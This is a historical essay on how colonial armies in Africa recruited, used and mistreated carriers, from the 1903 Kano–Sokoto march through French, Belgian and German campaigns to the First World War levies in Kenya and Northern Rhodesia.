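Morland left Zaria on 29 January and camped six miles from Kano on the night of 2 February. The next morning he left his carriers in a zariba, a camp fenced with thorn bushes, guarded by two officers and 75 men, and attacked the city. His guns breached a gate, and the storming party met only slight resistance inside the walls. The London Gazette (1903) records that the column was ready to go on by 9 February, but Morland had orders to wait for Kemball, who arrived on the 13th. They set out on the 16th and were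 about 100 miles to the north-west by the 22nd, averaging some fourteen miles a day, faster than either march to Kumasi.

The scarcity of water was the greatest obstacle on the road to Sokoto, according to a cable in the Gisborne Times, *Northern Nigeria* (1903). On 25 February the column marched 27 miles without finding any. The shortage was harder on the carriers than on most others, since they marched the same distance under a load.

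Carriers were also close to the fighting. On 26 February, 45 mounted infantry met a large force retreating towards Kano and formed a square around their horses. Carriers and prisoners held the animals while horsemen charged the square repeatedly for two hours. Near Sokoto, attackers killed one straggling carrier and wounded another.

Cold and sickness did much more harm. The harmattan, a dry wind from the Sahara, blows across Hausaland in the months when armies preferred to march, and nights on the high plains are cold. Many of the carriers probably came from the warmer river valleys, where the army did most of its recruiting. When the column reached Kaura on 27 February, it had so many cases of chest disease that Kemball set up a fortified post for people who could not go on. The London Gazette lists the post's occupants as four British officers and non-commissioned officers, 97 African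 soldiers, 21 of them sick, and 115 sick carriers. The rest of the force left on 3 March and occupied Sokoto on the 15th after feeble resistance.

The final return in Kemball and Morland's dispatches (1903) gives a higher count for Kaura, presumably because more people fell ill there or came in later.

| Left sick at | Soldiers | Carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Kano | 27 | 11 |
| Kaura | 57 | 124 |
| Chagale, south of Sokoto | 22 | 85 |
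| Total | 106 | 220 |

If there were between one and one and a half carriers for each soldier, carriers fell sick at a higher rate. The difference in deaths was wider. The same return records 56 deaths between 29 January and 21 March, 52 of them from disease. Apparently, 48 of the dead were carriers. Kemball wrote that "not a few" soldiers and carriers died from the effects of the harmattan, but he gave no figure. He also described long marches with too little water, so the wind may not have been the only cause.

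### What set the timetable

Transport affected the timetable most in 1873–74. Wolseley needed full depots before he could use his white battalions, and he had to withdraw before the fever season. When the Fante carriers left, he had to find other people to stock the depots. Scott entered Kumasi eighteen days earlier in the season than Wolseley had, partly because he had better transport and partly because he had no battles to fight.

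In 1895–96 the dry season determined when the expedition could start. The carriers were then able to keep to the commander's schedule because the governor had begun collecting them more than six weeks before the main body marched. In 1900 the siege determined the date, and Willcocks had to march whether or not the road was ready.

The chain of command held the column at Kano for a week after it was ready to leave, but the shortage of carriers delayed troops farther back. When trouble broke out in the Kabba district, the only transport available for a punitive expedition was 107 gun carriers from the Southern Nigeria contingent. They were still away when Kemball's order arrived to send a company and a convoy to Argungu, west of Sokoto. The London Gazette reports that the convoy left on 3 March with an incomplete company and fewer carriers than Kemball had asked for. These shortfalls might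 have mattered if the enemy force at Sokoto had been bigger.

The Kumasi expedition of 1895–96 had about nine carriers for each soldier, while the Nigerian columns had between one and one and a half. Much of this gap arises because the Kumasi count includes every carrier along the route from the coast, whereas the Nigerian figures leave out the people who had already carried stores to Zaria. The Kumasi ratio falls to about three if only the 5,356 carriers who served the units and the supply column beyond Kwisa are counted.

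Differences in the armies and the country they crossed probably explain the rest of the gap. Most of the soldiers in the Nigerian columns were African, and few people were entitled to hammocks or European rations. Kemball ordered a month's rations for only 50 Europeans. Political officers also obtained food for the column as it advanced. Lugard wrote that the supplies had proved "amply adequate without excess" and gave much of the credit to Captain Abadie, the intelligence officer who had helped arrange them.

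## How did French, Belgian and German expeditions use carriers?

The British marches to Kumasi in 1874 and 1896 were short, but other colonial powers had to supply garrisons at the end of longer footpaths for years at a time. Villages that could provide carriers for one campaign could not always keep providing them, and people on several of these routes fought back.

### Dahomey and Madagascar

In 1892 Colonel Alfred Dodds invaded Dahomey, in present-day Benin, with about 2,000 soldiers and some 2,600 porters. The porters came mostly from Porto-Novo, a kingdom under French protection whose ruler was an enemy of Dahomey's King Behanzin. At first Dodds followed the river Ouémé, where gunboats and canoes could move his stores. In early October he left the river for the capital, Abomey, some 50 kilometres to the west. Porters then had to bring up food, cartridges and drinking water and take back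 the wounded. In mid-October the column ran so short of water that Dodds drew back to wait for supplies and reinforcements. This shortage and strong resistance from Dahomey's army delayed his entry into Abomey until 17 November. He had about 1.3 porters per soldier, close to the ratio in the Nigerian columns, which could also use a river for part of the way.

In 1895 the French tried to conquer Madagascar mostly without porters. The island has no tsetse, so mules could work there. General Jacques Duchesne landed about 15,000 soldiers at Majunga, on the north-west coast, with thousands of mules and some 5,000 two-wheeled metal carts. The carts needed a road, but Madagascar's rulers had avoided building any that might help an invader, and Malagasy porters carried the island's trade along footpaths. Duchesne's soldiers and labourers spent months digging a road through malarial valleys, and disease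 disabled much of the force.

In September Duchesne stopped work on the road at Andriba, well over halfway to the capital, Antananarivo, and set off for the city with about 4,000 soldiers and nearly 3,000 pack mules. They took it sixteen days later. Between 5,000 and 6,000 members of the expedition died, almost all of them from disease and about 25 in battle. Porters could have caught malaria too, so using them would not necessarily have saved lives. But people and pack mules could have used a much rougher path, so the army would have spent less time digging in the valleys.

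### The path around the Congo rapids

King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State as his own possession from 1885 to 1908. Ocean ships could sail up the Congo as far as Matadi, where rapids blocked the river. Thousands of kilometres of navigable water began above the rapids, at Léopoldville (now Kinshasa). Until a railway opened in 1898, carriers moved goods between the two ports along a path of some 230 miles. They took up rifles, cartridges, cloth and provisions, including stores for the war of 1892–94 against Swahili-Arab traders, and brought down ivory and rubber. They also carried river steamers in pieces. In the early 1880s they took up the missionary George Grenfell's steamer, the *Peace*, in about 800 loads.

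The novelist Joseph Conrad walked this path in the summer of 1890 to take up a job on a steamer. According to his diary, he left Matadi on 28 June with a caravan of 31 men and finished the march on 1 August. He rested at Manyanga for more than two weeks and covered about 12 miles on each day he marched. He passed two dead bodies and a skeleton tied to a post. His companion fell ill, and Conrad expected trouble from the carriers, who had to carry the heavy man in a hammock.

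The Kongo people along the route had long experience of the caravan trade, and at first many carried for pay. But by the early 1890s the route needed about 50,000 porters a year, and state agents used force to get them. In December 1893 a chief named Nzansu led a revolt. His followers killed Eugène Rommel, a state agent who had seized men for the caravans, and burned his post. The railway removed most of this demand, but it took eight years to build, and by the official count about 1,900 people died building it.

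### Marchand and the route from Loango

Brazzaville, the French post across the river from Léopoldville, depended on a separate path from the coast at Loango. This route was close to collapse when Captain Jean-Baptiste Marchand landed in the summer of 1896 on his way to claim the upper Nile for France. Two articles from the *Journal des débats* discuss the causes; they are reprinted in entreprises-coloniales.fr's *Mission Marchand ou Mission Congo-Nil* (2024), a collection of French press reports. The colony had given a contractor the right to requisition porters in the villages. Each porter had to carry 30 to 40 kilograms to Brazzaville, 500 kilometres away, within thirty days. Anyone who arrived late had to do a number of days of forced labour.

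Meeting the deadline meant covering about 17 kilometres a day, roughly the pace of the British soldiers who walked back from Kumasi. But those soldiers had carriers for their kit, while a Loango porter's load could weigh 88 lb, well above the German limit. The path was also difficult, especially in the rains.

By September the people between Comba and Brazzaville, whom the newspaper called Bateke, were in revolt and looting caravans. A company of Senegalese riflemen on its way to the Ubangi, a tributary of the Congo, had to turn back and fight them. The newspaper reported one rifleman dead and five wounded, but gave no figure for the other side. Officials could no longer recruit porters, and supplies stopped for every French post on the Congo and the Ubangi. Marchand's soldiers had to suppress the revolt before his own supplies could move freely.

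In December 1897, *Le Temps* reported that the expedition had more than 3,000 loads, including a dismantled steamer, the *Faidherbe*. At 30 to 40 kilograms each, the loads weighed 90 to 120 tonnes in total. *Le Temps* did not give the number of carriers, which could have been much smaller than 3,000 if each made several trips, or larger if new people took over along the way.

Beyond Brazzaville, the French relied more on rivers, which required African paddlers. In January 1897 one official on the Ubangi had a convoy of 41 canoes with 550 Banziri paddlers. Marchand's men later took the steamer apart again to cross from the Congo basin to the Nile basin. Zande rulers allied with France provided many of the carriers for this stretch, where the boiler had to be moved on log rollers. Marchand reached Fashoda on 10 July 1898, just over two years after he left Marseille.

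### The Voulet–Chanoine column

Captain Paul Voulet and Lieutenant Julien Chanoine set out east for Lake Chad in 1898 from the French territories on the Niger. They had no depots ahead of them, so their carriers had to stay with the column. According to a review of Bertrand Taithe's history *The Killer Trail* in the London Review of Books, the column in early 1899 had 600 soldiers, 600 to 800 porters, 200 women and 100 slaves. It also had 150 horses, 100 mules and donkeys, 20 camels and 500 cattle. In August 1899 The Spectator reported about a thousand followers, 600 of them armed, which leaves at most about 400 porters. The column later took in captives and may have grown to more than 2,000 people.

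Voulet's baggage weighed 30 tons and included hundreds of bottles of wine and spirits, an ice-making machine and a 20-volume encyclopedia. Divided among the porters, it would have been 37 to 50 kilograms each, so the pack animals presumably carried part of it. The baggage left almost no one to carry food. Two thousand people eating 2.5 lb each would need 5,000 lb a day. Even if every porter had carried 60 lb of food and nothing else, the column would have had only seven to ten days' supply, not counting the cattle. It also needed 40 tons of water a day, far more than it could carry, so it had to march from one water source to the next.

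Jean-Baptiste Chaudié, the governor of French West Africa, had warned the minister of colonies that a convoy of 800 porters would cause serious trouble even inside French territory. Beyond it, he wrote, hunger would drive the column to pillage villages, porters would run away and Voulet would have to use violence.

At each village, Voulet and Chanoine's column demanded all the cattle and provisions the people had, or more. If the villagers did not give in at once, the soldiers looted the village and killed them. They killed 101 people at Sansané Haoussa, and more than a thousand corpses lay at Birnin Konni when Lieutenant-Colonel Arsène Klobb passed through. Many of the column's porters were slaves. Voulet and Chanoine had runaway porters hanged slowly, with their feet over a fire.

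At Timbuktu, Klobb had advised Voulet to travel with less. The government now sent Klobb after the column to investigate and, if necessary, take command. Because he travelled lightly, he soon caught up. Voulet and 80 men ambushed and killed him on 14 July 1899. Within a week, the column's own soldiers had turned on Voulet and Chanoine, and both were dead.

The review gives no death toll for the porters. Someone destroyed the two captains' notes and photographs and Klobb's papers before the French authorities arrived, and the surviving officers had good reason to blame everything on the dead. Descendants of the villagers have asked France, through United Nations organisations, to acknowledge the crimes and make amends. France has refused, according to Carayol's *The bloody 19th-century military mission that still sours relations*.

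### Supplying the conquest of Chad

In April 1900 three French expeditions, one of them made up of the remains of Voulet's column, defeated Rabah, the ruler of Bornu, at Kousseri, south of Lake Chad. The French then had to feed an occupying force of 700 to 800 soldiers. Supplies came from the south by way of the Congo and Ubangi rivers. Cantournet (2001) writes in *L'axe de ravitaillement du Tchad entre 1900 et 1905* that porters were the only usable transport between Fort-Sibut and Fort-Crampel, two posts in Ubangi-Shari, now the Central African Republic.

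The two posts were about 150 kilometres apart, or roughly eight stages. In a simple relay, carrying food for 750 soldiers over that distance takes about 500 carriers a day if they find their own food, and about 750 if they eat from the loads. Ammunition, packing and building materials would add to this. Voulet's column had a similar number of porters, but the garrison in Chad needed that many every day of the year. Even 500 carriers a day comes to about 180,000 days of work a year, most of which fell on the villages near the path.

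Many of these villages belonged to the Mandja, a farming people. French officials and their guards took women and children hostage until the men came to carry. Families left their villages and hid in the bush, and some of the Mandja attacked convoys and posts. As more people fled, those who stayed had to carry more often.

Cantournet attributes many violent incidents to the shortage of French supervisors and the poor quality of some. In one case, which caused an outcry in France, officials at Fort-Crampel killed a prisoner in 1903 with an explosive charge tied to his back. The government sent Pierre Savorgnan de Brazza, the colony's founder, to investigate, and he died at Dakar on the way home. According to Cantournet, neither the journalists nor the deputies who fought over the affair were very scrupulous or objective, which made it almost impossible to get a clear idea of what had happened.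 The government withheld the inquiry's report, which was not published until 2014.

### German columns and stations

Porters usually outnumbered soldiers in the columns that conquered German East Africa between 1889 and 1893. Officers used prisoners of war as porters, took men from villages or ordered chiefs to supply them. Greiner describes an expedition that threatened Merere, chief of the Sangu in the south-west, until he provided porters. These men deserted within days, and the column had to return to Merere's capital and demand more. Conscripts almost always dropped their loads and ran when fighting began. Lieutenant Tom Prince chained his conscripts, although he knew that this left them no chance if an enemy attacked.

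On 17 August 1891 Hehe warriors ambushed a German column near Iringa and killed 10 European officers, 290 soldiers and 200 porters. The army soon adopted a square formation with the porters and loads in the middle. Even so, in a battle at Moshi in June 1892, officers sent porters into the line of fire to bring back a cannon. Chief Meli's men shot the porters carrying the gun carriage and then those carrying the barrel, and the Germans lost the gun. The historian Erick Mann estimates that 800 to 1,100 porters were killed or wounded during the conquest, almost as many as among the soldiers.

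Some officers had their own porters killed. In April 1893 a staff surgeon, Julius Schwesinger, found his porters stealing from a village and ordered soldiers to fire on them. Six died, and he had four others shot without questioning them.

After the main campaigns, the government had to supply more than twenty inland stations. Around 1900 almost 8,000 porters worked for it between the coast and the interior. This figure includes the professionals whom the Central Depot hired at Dar es Salaam, but not people who carried for a day or two, between districts, or for the army. Inland stations mostly recruited by force. In 1898 the station at Kilimatinde sent 1,200 "volunteers" to the coast, most of them chained convicts or compulsory labourers. Chiefs and headmen had to produce carriers on request, and officials often punished those who failed. Elsewhere soldiers took men from nearby villages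 to carry the loads to the edge of their district, where other conscripts took over.

The government also tried to control the pace. By 1906 it had timetables for about 170 routes, with an average march of roughly 20 kilometres a day and a day's halt after every six days. The army could go much faster. One officer, Georg von Prittwitz und Gaffron, regularly covered 38 to 45 kilometres in up to eight hours. Greiner attributes such speeds to better roads, where they existed, and to drilling permanent porters. The pace could be dangerous. On one cold day in January 1898, seven of Prittwitz's fourteen porters collapsed after an hour and a half.

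The official return for the Maji Maji War of 1905–07 lists 66 dead porters, slightly fewer than the number of dead African soldiers. Greiner thinks the true number was much higher, because columns sometimes left weak porters behind to die. In a 1968 interview, Selemani Msiwanda remembered women coming out to meet returning carriers near the town of Korogwe. Some found their husbands missing, and nobody could say where the men were.

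### Why German roads did not replace porters

Rain washed out the German highways, and heavy carts got stuck on them. Greiner (2022) adds in *Colonial Schemes and African Realities* that the people who had to build the roads resisted, and that porters often preferred the old paths.

Station commanders conscripted men, women and children from the surrounding villages for road work. From 1898, people who had not paid the new hut tax also had to work on the roads. On the road from Lindi to Masasi, a police commander took a hundred people a day from one village until they had worked off the village's tax, then moved on to the next. In Kisaki, people asked whether they were the slaves or debtors of Europeans. The government sent soldiers against villagers who openly refused to work, in the Tabora district in 1899 and at Kisaki in 1901.

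Villagers were supposed to clear each road at least twice a year. Quiet neglect was harder to stop because officials could rarely check far from their stations. In 1898 Prittwitz followed a path where a local official had ordered the grass cut to a width of two metres. Six days later he learned that the cleared stretch ended at the limit of that official's influence.

The routes were often unsuitable for porters. Engineers planned them for carts, with hairpin bends on hills and straight stretches across plains, sometimes far from wells and markets. Porters who bought their food each day had little use for a shorter road where none was sold. In 1900 the official Karl Ewerbeck saw hundreds of porters a day on the new road close to Kilimatinde and Mpwapwa. Two days' march from either town the road was deserted, because caravans were using two older paths beside it.

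In 1904 the German parliament granted 10.8 million marks over eighteen years for a much larger road programme. Governor von Götzen planned nineteen roads, and in March 1905 the government gave itself the power to make any man work on them unpaid. A colonial newspaper warned in April that this might embitter the Ngindo, who needed the time for their fields and for collecting rubber. When the Maji Maji War began a few months later, the Ngindo were among the first to fight. They reportedly destroyed the kilometre stones along a road they had been forced to build. Taxes and compulsory cotton growing were among the war's other causes.

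Roads meant to reduce the need for porters took labour from the villages that supplied porters and their food. People near Lindi told an interviewer in 1968 that they had expected the roads to bring tax collectors, more beatings and more carrying.

### Hiring, requisition and seizure

| Force or route | Main source of transport labour | Effect on speed and supply |
|---|---|---|
| Dahomey, 1892 | Porters from an allied kingdom | Column advanced slowly once it left the river |
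| Madagascar, 1895 | Drivers and labourers, with mules and carts | Road-building took months; the last march, with pack mules, took sixteen days |
| Matadi–Léopoldville, to 1898 | Hired porters, then more and more force | Heavy traffic, with a revolt in 1893 |
| Loango–Brazzaville, 1896 | Contractor's requisitions in villages | Revolt stopped supplies |
| Voulet–Chanoine, 1899 | Forced porters, many of them slaves | Column depended on pillage |
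| Fort-Sibut–Fort-Crampel, from 1900 | Force and hostage-taking | Garrison in Chad got supplies, but villagers fled |
| German Central Depot, from 1895 | Hired professionals | Regular deliveries to inland stations |
| German war columns and inland stations | Chiefs' levies and seizure | Desertion forced columns to halt and find more people |

Hired professionals were the most dependable carriers over long distances, because they knew the work and the routes. But wages did not always stop them from deserting. In 1895 the acting governor of German East Africa, Lothar von Trotha, complained that porters who had signed on often threw away their loads and ran soon after leaving. Hiring worked best near ports and caravan towns, where experienced porters looked for work.

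A chief could produce a large number of people quickly, and the commander did not need his own recruiters. However, the chief had no authority over them on the march, so Merere could order the Sangu to report for duty but could not make them stay with the column. On the Kumasi expedition of 1895–96, by contrast, chiefs had supervised their own people on the road where possible.

Seizing people along the way required the least preparation but slowed the march. New conscripts competed for the lightest loads, so distributing the loads could take hours. Soldiers had to watch the carriers as well as the surrounding country, and they had to search for replacements after every desertion. Soldiers and porters also raided villages, and in October 1895 the German administration admitted that its own people were mainly responsible for the devastation along the caravan roads.

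## How were carriers obtained, and could they refuse?

The columns that conquered Africa got their carriers through wages, chiefs' levies and raids. All these methods returned in the First World War, when colonial governments needed far more people and wrote compulsion into law. Records from that war show much more clearly than earlier ones how recruitment worked and how people avoided it. They include wage scales, officials' letters and interviews that historians conducted with former carriers decades later. Much of this material comes from two British territories, the East Africa Protectorate (now Kenya) and Northern Rhodesia (now Zambia).

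### From wages to raids

Professional porters in the caravan towns could turn an employer down, but many other carriers had less choice. In a Kru gang, for instance, the headman made the contract, and a young man may have had little say in where he went.

Taxes pressured people to work without tying them to one employer. Colonial governments demanded a hut or poll tax, increasingly in cash, and a man with no crops or cattle to sell had to earn the money. He could choose between carrying, farm work and mining if he lived within reach of all three.

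Under a quota, the chief chose who would go. At Mpika in Northern Rhodesia, officials told each chief how many men to recruit every month, in proportion to the number of people under him. Gewald also describes a meeting at Chinsali in 1916 where officials offered chiefs a shilling for every ten recruits. Conscription laws, such as the one the Gold Coast passed for the Kumasi expedition in 1895, backed these demands with legal penalties. If a chief still produced too few people, soldiers or government messengers could go into the villages and take more.

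In practice these methods overlapped. *Pockets Full of Rupees, but Bodies Very Weak* (Pallaver 2019) describes how recruiters in the Kisii district of western Kenya lured young men to the government station by asking them to cut grass, then forced them to enrol as carriers.

### Pay and conscription in Kenya

The Protectorate had no carrier organisation when war broke out, and at first it relied on volunteers. The army particularly wanted men from the coast, who had experience of carrying. On 10 March 1915 the government fixed their pay at 15 rupees a month with rations. Other employers were already unhappy about the army's wages. In January the director of surveys had complained that some of his men had seven years' experience and earned only 10 rupees, according to Hodges. Dock workers in Mombasa earned about 30 rupees a month, according to 1914-1918-online's *Carrier Corps* (2015).

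| Worker | Monthly pay in rupees |
|---|---|
| Surveys Department worker, early 1915 | 8 to 10 |
| Swahili or Nyamwezi worker at Malindi, early 1915 | 12, without rations |
| Coast carrier for the army, March 1915 | 15, with rations |
| Headman of coast carriers, March 1915 | 20, with rations |
| Ordinary carrier, September 1915 | 5, with rations, rising to 6 after three months |
| Mombasa dock worker, during the war | About 30 |

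Good pay did not attract enough volunteers for long. Pallaver attributes this to heavy losses in the first operations, especially the failed British landing at Tanga in November 1914. Officials began to use force before they had clear legal authority. The 1914–15 district report for South Kavirondo, near Lake Victoria, stated that "the young men have been rounded up during the night". *Carrier Corps Recruitment in the British East Africa Protectorate 1914–1918* (Savage and Munro, 1966) quotes this report and describes officials' confusion about how much compulsion they could use.

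European settlers and their newspapers criticised this policy. They wanted more influence over the war effort and more control over African labour, and they complained that the army's wages made farm workers more expensive. Their campaign helped bring about the Native Followers Recruitment Ordinance of August 1915, which made chiefs and headmen responsible for recruiting men under the age of 35. A chief who did not produce the required number risked six months in prison or a heavy fine. Carriers had to serve for the whole war, although unskilled men could go home after nine months if conditions allowed.

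In September the government cut the ordinary carrier's pay to 5 rupees on the recommendation of the War Council, most of whose members were settlers. Charles Hobley, the provincial commissioner at the coast, pointed out that the council was only advisory, but the governor had accepted its proposal.

Pallaver puts these events in a different order, with the pay cut in July and the ordinance in September. In her account, low pay drove away the remaining volunteers and the government then turned to conscription. Hodges's order suggests that the government could pay so little because it no longer needed volunteers. His date for the cut is probably right, because he cites a telegram of 21 September in which Oscar Watkins, who commanded the carriers, announced the new rate. Officials may have agreed on it some weeks earlier.

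At the usual rate of 1s 4d to the rupee, the new wage was worth 6s 8d a month. Carriers on the Kumasi expedition of 1895–96 had earned a shilling a day, more than four times as much. The comparison is rough because prices and other wages differed between the two colonies. But the Gold Coast had also compelled its carriers to serve, so conscription did not require such low pay.

Carriers with special jobs were paid more. According to Pallaver, gun porters and mail carriers received 10 rupees after the cut. The carriers' handbook of 1917, which Hodges cites, lists 15 rupees for gun, signal and stretcher bearers, who also got boots and other items that ordinary carriers did not. Their work was more dangerous, and the army would have found trained men harder to replace.

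As on the Kumasi expedition, the army held back wages until the end of a man's service, though here it held back only part of them. After the war there were not enough silver rupees to pay everyone, so the government issued one-rupee paper notes solely to pay carriers. In 1920 it cancelled the notes' value without compensation, and carriers who had saved them lost those wages.

Conscription also gave employers a new threat. Nation's *The feet and arms of WW1* reports that a former cook of the writer Karen Blixen faced conscription into the Carrier Corps unless he returned to an earlier employer. Other people were protected by their legal status. In June 1917 Hobley proposed that the government should be able to conscript Arabs and Baluchis as carriers as well as soldiers, but the governor and his council refused. Savage and Munro explain that the refusal upheld the Arabs' claim to a different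 status from the rest of the population.

### The mass levy of 1917

By the beginning of 1917 the British had lost nearly 100,000 carriers through discharge, desertion and death, and the generals were planning another offensive. The General Staff asked for 160,000 more. Watkins told them this was unrealistic. General Hoskins, the British commander, asked John Ainsworth to take charge of the mass levy that began in March. Ainsworth was the provincial commissioner of Nyanza, in western Kenya, and the leading local expert on labour.

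The levy raised just under 120,000 people. Kenya supplied about 50,000 between April and the end of September, according to Pallaver. Estimates for Uganda range from about 6,000 to 12,000. Most of the rest presumably came from the British-occupied parts of German East Africa.

District officers in Kenya took over recruitment from chiefs, often using armed raids. A gun carrier whom Pallaver quotes remembered that "at least every house had to produce one young man". A woman described a line of men tied together, with ropes through their ears. Leah Nyamuiru Karuga, an elderly Kikuyu woman whom Hodges interviewed near Limuru in 1969, remembered the men leaving Kiambu: "we were left weeping, mourning."

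Mission schools gave their pupils little protection from the levy. In Kenya Province it took so many of them that mission work stopped. Missionaries also helped recruit carriers, and in April 1917 the Church of Scotland Mission supplied a battalion of them.

Many recruits were too weak to carry. Ainsworth wrote in May that their poor physique "has been a revelation to me". In eastern Uganda, doctors rejected about 34,500 of 42,000 men, or more than four in five. This figure comes from the acting governor, H. R. Wallis, who wanted to keep workers for Uganda's cotton crop. The Colonial Office suspected him of obstructing the levy. But H. B. Thomas, a carrier officer at one of the depots, also remembered a high rejection rate, with two out of three recruits failing the medical examination.

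The government called off the levy in August 1917. No more fit men were available in Kenya or Uganda, and officials feared risings. The Kikuyu district report for 1917–18 described a reserve where "any spark might have caused a dangerous outbreak" and headmen who were plainly afraid. There was no general rising in Kenya, and the colonial authorities reported that recruitment had passed without "untoward incidents".

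### Hiding, flight and desertion

Many men fled or hid before recruiters reached them. In the Kitui district of Kenya, whole communities went into the bush in 1915–16. Some men fled to Uganda, and others moved to European farms in the Rift Valley, where they were safe as squatters, who lived on a settler's land and usually worked for him in return. Settlers who had campaigned for conscription therefore gained labourers who were trying to escape it. Other men avoided carrier service by volunteering as soldiers.

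At first a man could also mislead the army about his identity. Hodges thinks that before 1916 many people may have enlisted more than once under different names, or in different units. The Military Labour Bureau, which took over the carriers in February 1916, made this much harder. It gave each carrier a depot number and a metal identity disc, the *kipande*, took fingerprints and refused to pay anyone who was not on its books. Carrier Police tried to prevent desertion. After the war the government kept the *kipande* to control the movement of African workers.

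Desertion was highest during offensives, as at Moshi in 1916 and later that year at Dodoma and Mikesse. Marius N'gang'a Karatu, another of the people Hodges interviewed, deserted at Moshi, but the army caught him, caned him and kept him in service. Deserters at Moshi had some chance of getting home because it is close to the Kenyan border. Those farther south faced a walk of hundreds of miles with little prospect of food or help, and Watkins believed that many who tried it died.

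Carriers from Kenya had a stronger reason to desert after the British advance of 1916. Until then they had mostly served tours of six to nine months near home. Now they were in unhealthy country far to the south and no longer knew when the army would release them.

Some deserters took equipment with them. In 1915 a group of machine-gun porters who had once been German soldiers deserted with their guns. Officials in the Protectorate then stopped recruiting residents who came from German East Africa. A year later the British were recruiting tens of thousands of people in German East Africa.

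German and British recruiters competed for the same villagers. Ludwig Deppe, a doctor with the German forces, found villages almost deserted because people feared that soldiers would put them on a rope and make them carry. Gewald quotes a recollection that recruiters "used to chase people as if they were chasing chickens". People who hid could not easily work their fields. The historian Felicitas Becker, cited by Gewald, writes that many had to choose between risking forced carrying and starving in the forest.

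It is hard to say how many men avoided recruitment. Hodges believed that recruiters took nearly every able-bodied man they could find in the main recruiting provinces of Kenya, and almost all of the roughly sixty men he interviewed had served. But he was looking for people who remembered the Carrier Corps, so his interviews are a poor guide to how many had avoided it.

### Northern Rhodesia: volunteers, quotas and broken contracts

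The British South Africa Company governed Northern Rhodesia with few officials, and by late 1915, after many had left to fight in Europe, it had 76 district officers for more than 800,000 people. At first this was enough to recruit carriers, because many men came willingly. Fikizolo Jere, an Ngoni veteran, recalled in 1980 that men in his village were glad to go because they would have work and pay. *War, Mobilisation and Colonial Crisis in Northern Rhodesia, 1914-1916* (Yorke 2016) gives the usual wage as 10 shillings a month, rising to 17s 6d for first-line carriers. At Serenje carriers received five shillings in cash and six yards of calico. The work even attracted a few mission teachers, one of whom was fined for leaving his school.

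Some recruits already distinguished between carrying and going to war. A group of Ila men demanded "a definite statement that they would not be taken right up to the war". Most journeys were fairly short until May 1916, when Brigadier-General Edward Northey invaded German East Africa from the south-west. After that, carriers marched much farther, often cold and hungry, and many complained of whippings. One veteran told Yorke that people were afraid of the very name of war and thought, "if I go this way I will die".

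Officials depended on chiefs to fill the growing quotas, but the chiefs' power was limited. At a meeting in Mumbwa in September 1915, chiefs met a request for carriers with silence. One or two then said that most of the young men were already at work and that the chiefs no longer had any control over them. They said others were waiting to see whether their friends came back safely, and with how much money. The magistrate, E. S. B. Tagart, toured the district and raised 214 men, though in one village he saw only women.

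Other chiefs used the demand for carriers to seek larger subsidies, hunting rights and guns. Mpeseni, the paramount chief of the Ngoni, offered carriers and police recruits if the government would help chiefs "to use our influence". Officials in Mumbwa made the sons of helpful chiefs government messengers. Officials put off the requests for guns, but in 1919 they gave the chiefs at Fort Jameson £120 and ten rifles. A chief who openly opposed recruitment took a serious risk. In neighbouring Nyasaland, now Malawi, the government deposed and exiled the Ngoni chief Chimtunga for protesting against it.

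In February 1917, Lawrence Wallace, the Company's administrator, wrote to London that chiefs would help "if we support them by punishing those men under them who disobey their orders". Near the border, officials brought in recruits "at the end of a rope". Wallace later claimed in a lecture that there had been no forced labour.

The worst case that Yorke found took place around Lake Bangweulu in July 1916. Men had left several villages to avoid carrying, and H. B. Goodall, the native commissioner at Nsumbu Island, ordered his messengers and overseers to arrest their wives. The women suffered rape, torture and serious assault. An inquiry severely reprimanded Goodall, and a court sent one overseer and one messenger to prison. The victims received five shillings in compensation, about half a month's pay for an ordinary carrier. French officials had also taken hostages from the Mandja fifteen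 years earlier.

Volunteers could also lose the right to leave. In October 1916 Colonel Murray, one of Northey's column commanders, demanded the arrest of carriers who had gone home. C. R. B. Draper, the district commissioner, replied that some had signed on for only two or three months and that the column had kept them longer. He summarised the men's explanation: "we have finished our time, are tired, and must make gardens."

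In December, 70 carriers left the column together, and another 250 followed. Northey insisted that every man stay until someone relieved him, even if his contract was for a fixed period. Draper obeyed, but recorded that he considered this legally wrong. Some carriers had reported to their home stations, believing they had completed their contracts, and officials punished them as deserters. The Company's directors protested in London, but the Colonial Office accepted Northey's view.

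Many men avoided military carrying by taking work on European farms, at salt workings or mission stations, or in the mines of Katanga and Southern Rhodesia. Missionaries at Chilonga counted 137 Christians who had left for the Congo or perhaps the Transvaal. Northern Rhodesia restricted recruitment for outside mines and farms during the war, which left fewer alternatives for those who stayed. In the Bangweulu swamps, one man who was ordered to march stabbed a messenger in the arm.

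People also blamed their chiefs. In late 1917 someone wrote an anonymous letter to Chief Mpeseni comparing him to Judas and accusing him of causing the deaths of the men he had sent. Officials thought the letter dangerous enough to ask the police in Southern Rhodesia to help find the writer.

### Empty gardens and the ban on compulsion

Carriers were most useful in the dry season, when the paths were passable. In much of Northern Rhodesia, men also used these months to cut trees and prepare new gardens. Wallace estimated that cultivation suffered if more than a third of the 80,000 available men in the eastern half of the territory were away at once. Hodges cites Wallace's figure of more than 40,000 at work in the dry season, about half of the available men.

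Yorke reproduces official figures for the year to March 1917 that support this. On average over the year, about 14% of taxable men were doing war transport and road work in the north-east. Another 33% worked for civilian employers, although some carriers may be counted in both groups. The taxable men included the old and the sick, so the share of fit men away from home was even larger.

Food shortages also worsened the army's transport problem, because carriers could no longer buy rations on the road. Early in 1916 there was near-famine on the road to Fife. To relieve it, the authorities gave up a sixth of the flour meant for the northern troops, and they had to put considerable pressure on people to work as carriers. On another route, starving Lozi carriers left the line to eat unripe maize in the fields.

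The absence of men was not the only cause of famine. Armies requisitioned grain, German irregulars raided villages near the border, and British officials burned some of the same villages to move the people inland. German East Africa suffered more because both armies took food and people there. In Kenya, the demand for carriers reduced the rice crop in Nyanza, and sick men came home in 1918 to famine and influenza.

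By then officials had seen that conscription could provoke revolt. In 1915 John Chilembwe, a clergyman in Nyasaland, led a revolt that Pallaver describes as a response to the forced recruitment of carriers, though Yorke mentions anti-war grievances as only part of its cause. In 1917 a much larger rising began in Barue, in Portuguese East Africa, where the authorities had been seizing people for military service. The Company's directors in London immediately feared similar trouble in Northern Rhodesia.

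In October 1917 Wallace proposed higher wages for men on their third or fourth call-up, compensation for lost cattle and burned villages, and thousands of hoes to help people farm again. The War Office and the Treasury refused to pay. In late September 1918 the Colonial Office, which feared a rebellion, banned the forced recruitment of carriers in Northern Rhodesia. Yorke thinks the ban effectively ended the territory's part in supplying the campaign.

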